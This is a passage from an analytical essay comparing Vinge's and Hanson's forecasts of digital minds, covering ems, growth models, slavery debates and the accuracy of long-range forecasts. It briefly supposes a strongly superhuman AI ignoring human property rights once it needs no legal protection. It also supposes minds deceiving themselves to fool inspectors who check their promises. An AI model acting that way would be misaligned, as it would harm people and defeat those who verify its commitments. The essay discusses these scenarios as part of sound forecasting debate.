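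The thesis doesn't cover every goal. A machine that wants to make one cup of tea needs few resources, and a weak agent among strong ones may be safer with few possessions. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) mentions another possible exception in a footnote. Greater intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would count against the thesis if the machines also had suitable moral motives. Where the thesis does apply, an economist can use it to predict demand for energy and materials without knowing the minds' tastes, but not to predict whether they will use the materials for hospitals or benches.

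### The exchange of 2008

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether AIs would behave as economic agents. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses contained "a lot of opaque agents running around", which were much like humans but cheaper and more numerous. In Hanson's future, as Yudkowsky saw it, the economy grows much faster but little else changes. Yudkowsky wanted to ask what would happen when somebody redesigned the agents' minds. He pointed out that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human one, and that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century. Hanson's formulas usually have only one quantity for labour, which hides these differences.

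Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that people usually accuse economists of assuming too little humanity, not too much. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume agents who live for ever, know everything, make no mistakes, have selfish material desires and perfectly enforce every deal. No human being fits this description, so Hanson thought that, to a first approximation, economists can't usually tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He also listed what a better model of AIs might include. Like ems, they could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. They might also buy and sell parts of their minds, or let others look inside to confirm that they meant a promise. (A mind might get round this by deceiving itself first, so the inspector would also want a record of how it came by its beliefs.)

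Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about selfishness. Yudkowsky thought that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or at least need vastly more policing. Hanson thought it would need only somewhat more policing, because economists understand fairly well how selfish agents cooperate. For example, a shopkeeper who cares only about money will still give the right change if cheating would lose him customers.

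This is a good answer to the objection that AIs would be too strange to trade. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's main worry, that a redesigned mind might become far stronger than everyone else. Hanson lists perfect enforcement of deals among the standard assumptions, and such a mind would make enforcement doubtful. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect AIs to respect existing law, including human property, for fear of losing their own legal protection. AIs of similar strength would have that reason to obey the law, but an AI that needed no protection would not. One reader commented that he would need "extremely strong arguments" before relying on inherited property rights for humanity's long-term survival.

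### Forces without outcomes

Some critics doubt that economics can forecast even a society of ems. The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in Washington Monthly that he enjoyed *The Age of Em* but thought social science could identify the forces at work in a society without being able to predict their outcome. He drew loosely on Karl Popper, who attacked the belief that history follows laws we can use to predict its course, and more closely on the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner. Gellner thought we could find the principles that generate a society's range of options, even if "specific prediction continues to elude us".

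Farrell objected that Hanson expects societies to evolve quickly towards the most efficient arrangement. Farrell saw only limited convergence in real markets, and thought that politics and people's preference for others like themselves explained at least as much of it as efficiency did. For example, we can predict that drivers in a new country will settle on one side of the road to avoid collisions, but we can't use efficiency to predict which side.

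Hanson answered in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* that Farrell had confused climate with weather. Scientists can predict how extra carbon dioxide will change the range of weather to expect, even though nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Hanson asked what the point of studying examples of possible futures would be if we could learn nothing about which are likelier. He suspected that the disagreement was about confidence, because he had offered a single scenario with wide uncertainty.

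The comparison with climate suits his forecast of wages, where cheap copying pushes strongly in one direction whatever else happens. It suits forecasts of em marriage or religion less well, because any of several customs could persist once established, like driving on the left. Climate scientists can also test their models against long records, but there are no records of any em society.

### Free or enslaved

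Farrell also couldn't tell from the book whether ems would be free. In some passages, ems can tell that they are enslaved and refuse to cooperate, which leads to something like a free market. In others, Hanson seems to think slavery makes little difference to his predictions. This reminded Farrell of the jungle model. He recommended Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which copied minds fill vast hierarchies of exploitation and the techniques that create these minds can also reshape and break them.

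Hanson replied that much of the book doesn't depend on whether ems are slaves, though some parts do. He has a point about output and prices. If competition has already driven an em's wage down to the cost of its hardware and a bare living, an owner saves little by not paying wages, so the number of lawyers and the price of their work would be about the same whether ems were enslaved or free. But free ems could save a little and eventually buy firms, while enslaved ems would own nothing. The book's forecasts about wealth and politics are therefore much less reliable than its forecasts about output.

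Bryan Caplan (2016) expects brain emulations (ems) to be enslaved, largely for economic reasons. He argues that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human, and that their makers will choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. He thinks that, law and morals aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an owner can't tell how much they can do. An owner of ems could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and holding every later copy to the same standard. He considers rebellion unlikely because owners would breed ems for docility, like farm animals.

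Caplan concluded at Econlib (2016) that if owners copy the most "robot-like" people and enslave them, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong. Hanson challenged him to test this on five random pages. Caplan's results, in *Hanson's Predictions*, separate the forecasts that depend on the ems' characters from the ones that don't. He agreed, for instance, that the ability to copy a whole productive team would help good firms displace bad ones rapidly, which is an argument from selection. He rejected claims about how ems would form groups or cope with personal troubles, because he didn't think ems would have personalities in a human sense.

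He then lowered his estimate to 80 percent. Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Caplan had rejected 12 (63 percent) of the 19 claims that Hanson considered properly judged, and six of those rejections came from the idea that ems would be robot-like. Without that idea, Caplan would have rejected about 31 percent. Five pages are a small sample and both men had an interest in the score, but the count suggests that the choice of whom to copy matters a great deal to Hanson's sociology and much less to his economics.

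Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favour the most productive minds. Hanson had consulted dozens of studies of productivity and found none concluding that robot-like workers, or tortured slaves, do best at modern jobs. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, he then read up on the economics of slavery and still could not find a rationale for Caplan's view. Ems' speed would also make them hard to supervise. Peter McCluskey replied to Caplan that a human owner who checked on a typical em once a day would see it only once every three or four years of the em's own time. He compared this to employing sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago.

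Caplan is right that no standard theory predicts whom people will copy. But this uncertainty comes from human buyers and lawmakers, so it would exist even if the copies were no smarter than we are. It doesn't support Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence makes the future unknowable.

### Inhuman systems we already have

Agents unlike us may have arrived long ago. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He wrote that it created "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", meaning markets and modern bureaucracies. He avoided saying that these systems have purposes, and described them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", but constantly calculating and expanding.

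On this view, economists have been studying inhuman systems since Adam Smith, with some success. Danzig (2022) applies a similar idea in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*. He observes that all three reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on forms or prices, and look for patterns in them. He uses our experience with bureaucracies and markets to suggest what to expect from machines.

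Shalizi's argument is awkward for Vinge because it makes the coming singularity less special. It is also awkward for Hanson, because Shalizi says the last singularity made long-range extrapolation impossible, even for geniuses. Markets and bureaucracies are inhuman as systems, but they run on people, who need to eat and can go on strike. Much of what economists know about markets is knowledge of those people. A market of strongly superhuman minds would lack them, and they are the part of a market we understand best.

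### Would smarter minds make growth faster?

Hanson argued in 1998 that economics gives little support to Vinge's expectation that superhuman minds would speed up progress. If minds get quicker at some kind of calculation, through better thinking or faster hardware, the calculation becomes cheaper and output rises, but only once. Suppose an economy grows by 3 percent a year, and an improvement in its workers' intelligence lifts output overnight from 100 to 150. A year later output will be 154.5, so the economy will still have grown by 3 percent that year.

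He pointed out that average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly over the previous century without accelerating. Computers had been making engineers much "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' design problems had become harder.

Vinge's defenders can answer that superhuman minds would keep finding improvements. If each improvement makes the next easier to find, a series of one-time rises becomes faster growth. The evidence from other fields of research mostly favours Hanson. Thorstad reports that American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip-makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, as its productivity fell by a factor of 18.

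Unlike human researchers, digital ones can become more numerous through more efficient software, which lets the same computers run more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats such gains as population growth for AI labour. In its model, a fixed population of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth, because ideas get harder to find, while a growing population may be able to. So Hanson's argument holds for minds that become smarter once and stay the same in number, but it doesn't rule out rapid growth from minds that keep multiplying. His own forecast of monthly doubling relies on their numbers growing.

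### An equation that reaches infinity

Hanson also accepted in 1998 that growth rates may increase with the size of the world economy, though he thought that this had been happening for millennia and gave no reason to expect a break with the historical trend. A simple equation with this property is:

dY/dt = cY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, t is time in years, and c and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, cY^b, which rises as the economy gets bigger. If output starts at Y0, the solution is:

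Y = (Y0^(−b) − cbt)^(−1/b)

The quantity in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(cbY0^b), at which point output is infinite. With c = 0.03, b = 0.5 and Y0 = 1, this takes about 67 years (1/0.015).

| Year | Output | Growth rate per year | Output if growth had stayed at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 40 | 6.25 | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| 60 | 100 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% | 7.2 |
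| 66.6 | 1,000,000 | 3,000% | 7.4 |

Any value of b above zero leads to infinite output at a finite date, although with b = 0.01 it would take about 3,300 years. No real economy can follow the equation to that point. If energy use rose in step with output, it would hit the same sunlight limit as in Hanson's monthly doubling, here about eight months before the infinite date. Something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then. We can therefore conclude that the model will fail by the infinite date at the latest. We can't conclude that output will be enormous, because the missing factor might begin to matter when output has grown threefold rather than a millionfold.

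In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of this kind in which world population became infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Families began to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models believes in a literal infinity. He suggests treating it as physicists often do, as a sign of where a model must break down. He also points out that the usual equations omit what he calls the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, such as the time an AI system needs to produce its successor. If the first trip took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if no trip could take less than a month, at most 24 would fit, and the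 total gain would be finite however much each trip added. Growth might still be faster than any exponential, and Ord considers this the default for strong feedback loops.

### What recent models do about it

Economists now have many models of advanced AI, and their conclusions vary widely. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes work in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, depending on the scenario. The models also differ in whether they allow quantities to become infinite. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does, and proves that data and output both become infinite within a finite time.

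In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define an "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but they try to measure something more modest, whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stopped growing. They calculate that this would require each one-unit increase in capability, on an index that the research group Epoch AI publishes, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and rising. They call the uncertainty vast, but new data can prove the approach wrong within a few years.

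Other models put the missing limit into production. The best-known example is Jones's argument about weak links, whose consequences Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Every task in their model is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. By their formula, output would rise only about 3.6-fold if machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks and people still did the other 5 percent.

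Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines improve as fast as they have in American private business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need human labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* similarly concludes that, with unlimited computing power, human work is sure to last only if there is some essential physical task that machines can never do at any price.

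*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to this question of weak links. Growth data may not settle it soon. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, the growth paths with and without permanently human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, even though growth eventually explodes on one and falls to half a percent a year on the other.

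Jones and Tonetti also avoid the problem of unfamiliar agents, because they model AI as capital, like a combine harvester. In their model, AI has no aims of its own and can't own property, break a contract or merge with another AI. Their forecasts may be right about very capable machines that people own and control, but they do not describe a society whose members are machines.

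## How well long-range forecasts have done

Growth data may take decades to show which economic model is right, so the best available evidence on how far to trust such forecasts is how earlier ones turned out. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses this record to answer people who see little point in forecasting beyond the near future. He cites the falling costs of batteries and solar cells, about a thousand published technology forecasts, the 1967 book *The Year 2000* and a magazine article from 1900. Nearly all of these forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most gave a number or a date rather than a description of a society. The reviewer who liked the book but found its level of detail weird thought Hanson overstated his case.

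### Costs that follow a curve

The evidence on costs is the most rigorous. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They pretended to be in some past year, fitted each formula to the data available by then, and compared its predictions with what later happened. The two best-known formulas are:

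Moore's law: cost = B e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the number of units ever made, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. If w is 0.32, for example, cost falls by about 20 percent each time x doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as good. They perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If x grows at a steady rate g, the two formulas describe the same curve, with w = m/g.

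Errors grow as forecasts extend further into the future. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times for 2030.

They also had to drop one of the six formulas, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts for later years had large, erratic errors. Elaborate models often have this problem, which is a reason to be wary of detail in any forecast.

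Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if people had measured it in the same unit for at least ten years without a gap. This rule made their comparison possible, but it excluded products that changed so much that the old unit stopped making sense. A cost curve might therefore help forecast when ems will become cheap, if they ever exist, but it is of little use for forecasting how people will live afterwards.

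### Hundreds of forecasts, scored

Hanson reports that the thousand technology forecasts were significantly more accurate than random guesses, even at 10 to 25 years. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an article from the same project, looked at nine attributes that might affect accuracy. Only the forecaster's method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference.

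The funder Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could determine the outcomes of 435. She counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, unless the forecast gave its own range of dates. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35 percent succeeded.

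| Group | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: population | 135 | 41% |
| Subject: technology | 128 | 37% |
| Subject: the economy | 91 | 18% |
| Method: extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Method: scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Method: expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Economic forecasts did worst, but slightly more than half of them came from scenarios and games, so Mullins could not tell whether the subject or the method caused the errors. Either explanation is a reason to doubt Hanson's book, which is an economic scenario. But Hanson mostly argues about what would follow from cheap ems, whereas many of the failed forecasts gave national or world output in a particular year. An economist can be right that a tax will reduce smoking and still be wrong about next year's cigarette sales.

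The success rate hardly changed with forecast length, from 34 percent at ten years to 36 percent at more than twenty. The scoring rule may explain this, because it allowed more error in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast had to fall within a six-year window, while a thirty-year forecast had an 18-year window.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, found it hard to learn much from its results. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), he wrote that he was not convinced by the follow-up's or the earlier study's estimates of how well random guessing would have done. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and many made forecasts too vague to check. One group's 1980 prediction that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Another group's 1964 prediction of "sophisticated,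 high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count as one, or a machine that beat people at chess.

### *The Year 2000* and the year 1900

*The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45 percent came out as accurate. The judges were impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business. They gave their lowest ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives.

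Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct and that no other field scored above 50 percent. Hanson's book describes forecasts in the other fields as 50 percent correct, which mistakes the upper limit for an average. Albright attributes the difference to trends in computing that were already visible in 1967 and then continued.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, noticed that they also listed "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds as favourable as five to one. Those odds imply a probability of up to 83 percent, so they should have considered the innovations on the main list even more likely. Still, the 90 to 95 percent figure might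 not mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, and they said elsewhere that they were not trying to predict particular events.

Hanson's only example of a century-long forecast is John Watkins's 1900 article. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world and telephones that could call anywhere. He also expected people to exterminate all insects, put all city traffic underground, and grow strawberries as large as apples. A reviewer judged only eight of his 28 predictions even somewhat right.

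Watkins wrongly predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q, presumably because other letters can spell the same sounds. The reviewer compared this to Hanson's assumption that competition will push ems towards efficient institutions. Spelling reform would save schoolchildren a lot of time, but keeping the old spelling doesn't put anyone out of business. Many inefficient em customs may persist for the same reason.

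Hanson has a better example of forecasting what people will do with a technology, as he tries to do with ems. He worked from 1984 to 1993 on Xanadu, an early project to link documents across computers, and he says its participants correctly anticipated many key aspects of the World Wide Web. But this is a participant's account of his colleagues' successes, and no one has compared those successes with the group's mistakes.

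### Futurists and political experts

Individual futurists have mostly done worse. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded those on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check, and found none with a good record. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Luu thought the futurists applied a few big ideas, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew only superficially. People with deep knowledge of a field did much better. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's critic on em slavery, had a perfect score, mostly because he made cautious predictions and bet against other people's rash ones.

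These grades depend heavily on the grader. Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy for his own predictions. Volunteers checked them for *Assessing Kurzweil*, and the project's organiser judged him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The organiser reasoned that most of the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions, so even a 30 percent success rate would be much better than chance. In *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reader replies to Luu that they would have graded track records quite differently.

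The psychologist Philip Tetlock has avoided much of this trouble by asking experts precise questions and having them answer with probabilities. In 1988 and 1997 he asked which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last forecasts reached their deadline in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

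A related paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, scores how well the forecasters told the two kinds of country apart. A score of 1 means every country that went nuclear had received a higher probability than every country that didn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Scores on the border questions were lower, but all were at least 0.75.

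These results are impressive for 25-year forecasts, some of which spanned the collapse of the Soviet Union. However, Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They note that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. The study also had few participants, who answered in a hurry.

Experts still disagree widely about longer-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) to estimate threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups exchanged arguments for four months, with rewards for good ones, but neither changed the other's mind much.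 The superforecasters' short-range records don't show which group is right about AI in 2100.

### How much changed in between

None of these studies includes a forecast made in one of Hanson's eras about life in the next. Watkins came closest, since he wrote before most people had electricity or cars, but factories and railways had already existed for generations.

One rough measure of how far ahead a forecast looks is how many times the world economy doubles in the meantime. The economy grew about twentyfold during the twentieth century, which is a little over four doublings. An em economy that doubled every month would grow that much in less than five months. Output roughly tripled in the 33 years that Kahn and Wiener tried to foresee, and ems would need less than two months for that. If forecasts go wrong because the world changes, rather than simply because years pass, then most of Hanson's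 em era is further away, measured in doublings, than anything in the record. Hanson could reasonably reply that ems would mostly be adding more ems, so each doubling would bring less novelty than ours do, but that is also a forecast about ems.

Tetlock and colleagues rescored forecasts by specialists and generalists as if certain events had happened. The specialists' advantage grew in the scenario where Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but disappeared in the one where there had been a nuclear war. Specialists had already worried more than generalists about Iran, whereas many of them had discounted a war. Expertise helps with changes that experts take seriously, so it may not help with a change that their field has never studied.

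The record therefore shows that some things can be foreseen more than a few years ahead. It gives good support to forecasts of steady trends and slow-moving quantities, but weak support to detailed accounts of how a new kind of society would work.

### Vinge's dates

Vinge reached his dates by extending the trend in computer hardware, the kind of method that did best in Mullins's study. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody created such a mind before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

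Vinge first wrote that the event would come within thirty years. He then gave these dates in response to a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. In the 1960s, for example, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

As of December 2026, AI systems surpass nearly everyone at many kinds of mathematics and programming, and often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they are still unreliable in ways that a competent employee is not, and they can't do most physical jobs. Whether they already have greater-than-human intelligence depends on how the term is defined, and Vinge never defined it. The runaway he said would follow, in which developments expected to take a million years happen within a century, hasn't happened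 yet. His forecast is still open, and it looks far better than it did ten years ago. Even if it fails, we won't know how badly, because he said only that he would be surprised, without giving a probability.

Other forecasts in the essay are easier to score. Vinge wrote that people vastly underestimated the Internet, and he was right. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, which is happening, and then to cause true technological unemployment, which has not happened on a large scale. He also thought that improving human intelligence with computers was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than building AI. So far that looks wrong. He recommended chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and Kasparov played in one in 1998. But today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

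### Hanson's premise

Hanson guessed that the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale would be ems (emulations of human brains), arriving within about a century. No machine can do this yet, so he could still be right, but brain emulation is now far behind other kinds of AI.

Brain emulation is still at an early stage. Researchers have completely mapped the wiring of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, together with recordings of activity from many of its cells. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. Emulation also requires more than a map. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and nobody has yet produced an emulation that reliably behaves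 as the worm does.

In September 2019 Hanson still thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He told the interviewers for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the current boom did not look different from earlier ones, when people had also been dazzled by demonstrations. His main argument was about how suddenly research advances. If AI were on average two centuries away and might arrive in a single leap, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of it every year. Over T years, a yearly chance f adds up to:

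1 − (1 − f)^T

With f = 0.005, that is about 3.4 percent over the seven years to 2026. Hanson thought even this method overstated the chance of an early arrival, because innovation mostly consists of many small steps. A field that has taken 70 years to get halfway is unlikely to finish in the next five.

This reasoning is sensible if one knows roughly how far the field has come, but Hanson estimated that from his informal survey of AI researchers. In *AGI Timelines* (2016), written soon after Hanson's book came out, Peter McCluskey had explained why the survey might mislead. Hanson had taken the median of answers about separate subfields. McCluskey pointed out that if a subfield is a guess about how to build intelligence, one good guess can make most of the others obsolete. He already thought neural networks were doing this to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural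 selection. Neural networks have since taken over most of the field, including vision and translation, which once had their own methods.

McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15 percent chance of being basically right about the timing of AI other than ems, even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems. He also expected ems, if they came first, to speed up AI research, because the people chosen for copying would be unusually intelligent. He still thought Hanson's book would be valuable even if an em-dominated world lasted only ten years of the ems' own time, which is less than four days if they run at a thousand times human speed.

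### What survives if the premise fails

If the premise of a conditional forecast fails, the forecast is untestable rather than false. If ems never arrive, Hanson's forecasts about them will have been of little use to anyone planning for the future. The same is true if ems arrive after AI has taken over most work, because his forecasts assume that cheap ems come first.

The premise also assumes that ems are cheap to copy, that they can do nearly any job, that they have human motives, and that engineers can't redesign them. AI workers are cheap to copy too, and they may come to do nearly any job, but they don't have human motives and engineers can redesign them. So each of Hanson's conclusions has to be checked against the assumptions it depends on.

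| Hanson's conclusion about ems | What it depends on | Does it apply to copyable AI workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training adds little to the cost of each worker | Copying | Yes |
| The price of work falls towards the cost of running a worker | Copying and competition | Yes, for each task that AI can do as well as people |
| Human wages fall below what people can live on | Machines that can do nearly every job | Only if AI can do nearly every job |
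| The economy doubles in about a month | Factories that can make both workers and machines quickly | Only if AI and robots remove the need for human labour |
| Tasks last about an hour, and workers are religious | Human minds | No |

The first conclusion holds most clearly because a company can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies, as with the copied surgeon. The company doesn't need to find a person willing to be copied, so one of Caplan's objections doesn't apply.

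Hanson's forecast about wages is harder to apply to AI, because he expected ems to take over nearly every job at once and AI has improved unevenly. A system that writes excellent software may be useless at repairing a boiler, and while such gaps last, people who can do what AI can't may earn more. Hanson's theory still describes what would happen once the gaps closed, but not when they would close.

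## What each view let analysts say about digital minds

A forecast that nobody can check yet may still help people prepare. Vinge's and Hanson's views help with different preparations because each lets an analyst say a lot about some questions and almost nothing about others. The table compares what a believer in the prediction horizon and a follower of Hanson could say. The believer's answers come mostly from Vinge's 1993 and 1998 writings, and the follower's mostly from Hanson's *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*.

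| Question | Believer in the horizon | What the believer leaves out | Follower of Hanson | What the follower leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minds | Counting may make no sense once minds merge | Any number | Billions, perhaps trillions | Minds without clear boundaries |
| Wages | Lasting human unemployment would be a warning | Pay and prices afterwards | Close to the cost of running an em | Work that no human mind could do |
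| Speed of life | Far faster than ours | Daily life at that speed | Typically 1,000 times human speed | Minds that are better, not just faster |
| Voting and law | Very little | Courts, elections and property | Votes weighted by speed, and clans liable for their members | Rules for minds that merge |
| Personal identity | The lasting, separate self breaks down | Who would own or owe anything | Short-lived copies treat ending as forgetting | Selves that combine |
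| Values | Our ideas of good and evil may not fit | What the minds would want | Nearer to farmers' values than to ours | Values that somebody has redesigned |
| Welfare | Life need not be cruel | Whether anyone would be happy | Most ems think their lives are good | Whether they are right |
| What comes next | Perhaps one or two further phases | What those phases would be like | Something "even stranger" after a year or two | Nearly everything about it |

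Hanson bases one population estimate on a historical pattern. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 people, most farmers in communities of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in urban regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be about a trillion. Hanson calls the pattern "simple if mysterious", but three cases are a poor basis for predicting a fourth. Vinge had no comparable population to estimate, because the minds he imagined keep joining and separating.

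Hanson could say more about speed. Ems can run from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and their cost rises in proportion, so the fastest cost at least a trillion times as much to run as the slowest. Faster ems therefore have higher status. Hanson told Fitch that differences in speed would also break up any shared culture. An em could speed up to visit a faster group and hear its new music, but by the time it had slowed down and told its friends, the fast group would be listening to something else.

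The cost of running ems would also affect elections. If every em had one vote, a party could win by running huge numbers of very slow copies. For the price of one em at a thousand times human speed, it could run a billion at a millionth of human speed. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would give the billion copies no more total influence than the one fast em. But voting power would then be proportional to spending on computers, which few people today would call democratic.

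Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan, and the law to hold the clan liable for what any member does. The clan would then have a reason to keep its members honest, much as a company that pays for its drivers' accidents has a reason to check their brakes. Vinge made no similar predictions, such as who would judge a dispute between superhuman minds or enforce a debt.

Vinge makes a more radical claim about personal identity than Hanson does. He wrote that a world of merging minds undermines "the notion of persistent self", which for most of us is the basis of our existence. Hanson's ems keep their separate selves but get used to making "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks an em deciding whether to end a spur would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than see it as a choice about dying. He is less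 sure how ems would feel about copies that go on living beside them. He told Fitch he had really struggled with this, because no present relationship is much like it.

Hanson predicts ems' values from their poverty. He argues that farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people behave in ways that foragers would have disliked, and that those pressures have weakened as people have grown rich. Ems would earn barely enough to live on, so he expects farming values to return. He admitted to Fitch that this explanation of recent history is questionable. The prediction also assumes that employers can influence ems' values but not edit them.

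Hanson concludes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". They live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger or illness, and they remember agreeing to the work they do. They also remember plenty of leisure, but this is weaker evidence of a good life than it sounds, because many copies can remember the same holiday. If an em takes a week off and then splits into a thousand copies that each work for one day, they all remember the holiday, but there has been only one week of rest for nearly three years of work. Hanson mainly tries to predict what will happen, not what should, so he leaves readers to decide whether such a life is good. Vinge said only that his imagined world "need not be a cruel world".

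### Warning signs and precautions

Analysts who believe in the horizon can say more about the approach to superhuman minds than about the world after them. Vinge compared scenarios to find symptoms that would show which one was coming true. One symptom was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. Another was that the most effective research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers.

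In his most original suggestion, he imagined writing in 2050 to explain why superhuman machines had never arrived. He blamed software, proposing a half-serious law called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then add only six times as much to that maximum as a tenfold one. Large systems would keep failing, and progress would stall.

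Vinge thought the way engineers built their systems would show whether the singularity was coming. If they kept designing software step by step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the singularity was likely on its way, and in 10 or 15 years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms.

This sign has appeared, though somewhat later than Vinge guessed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, quotes OpenAI's statement that making its models is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming. Vinge didn't say how much the sign should raise anyone's confidence, but he named it 27 years in advance, and it was specific enough that it could have failed to appear.

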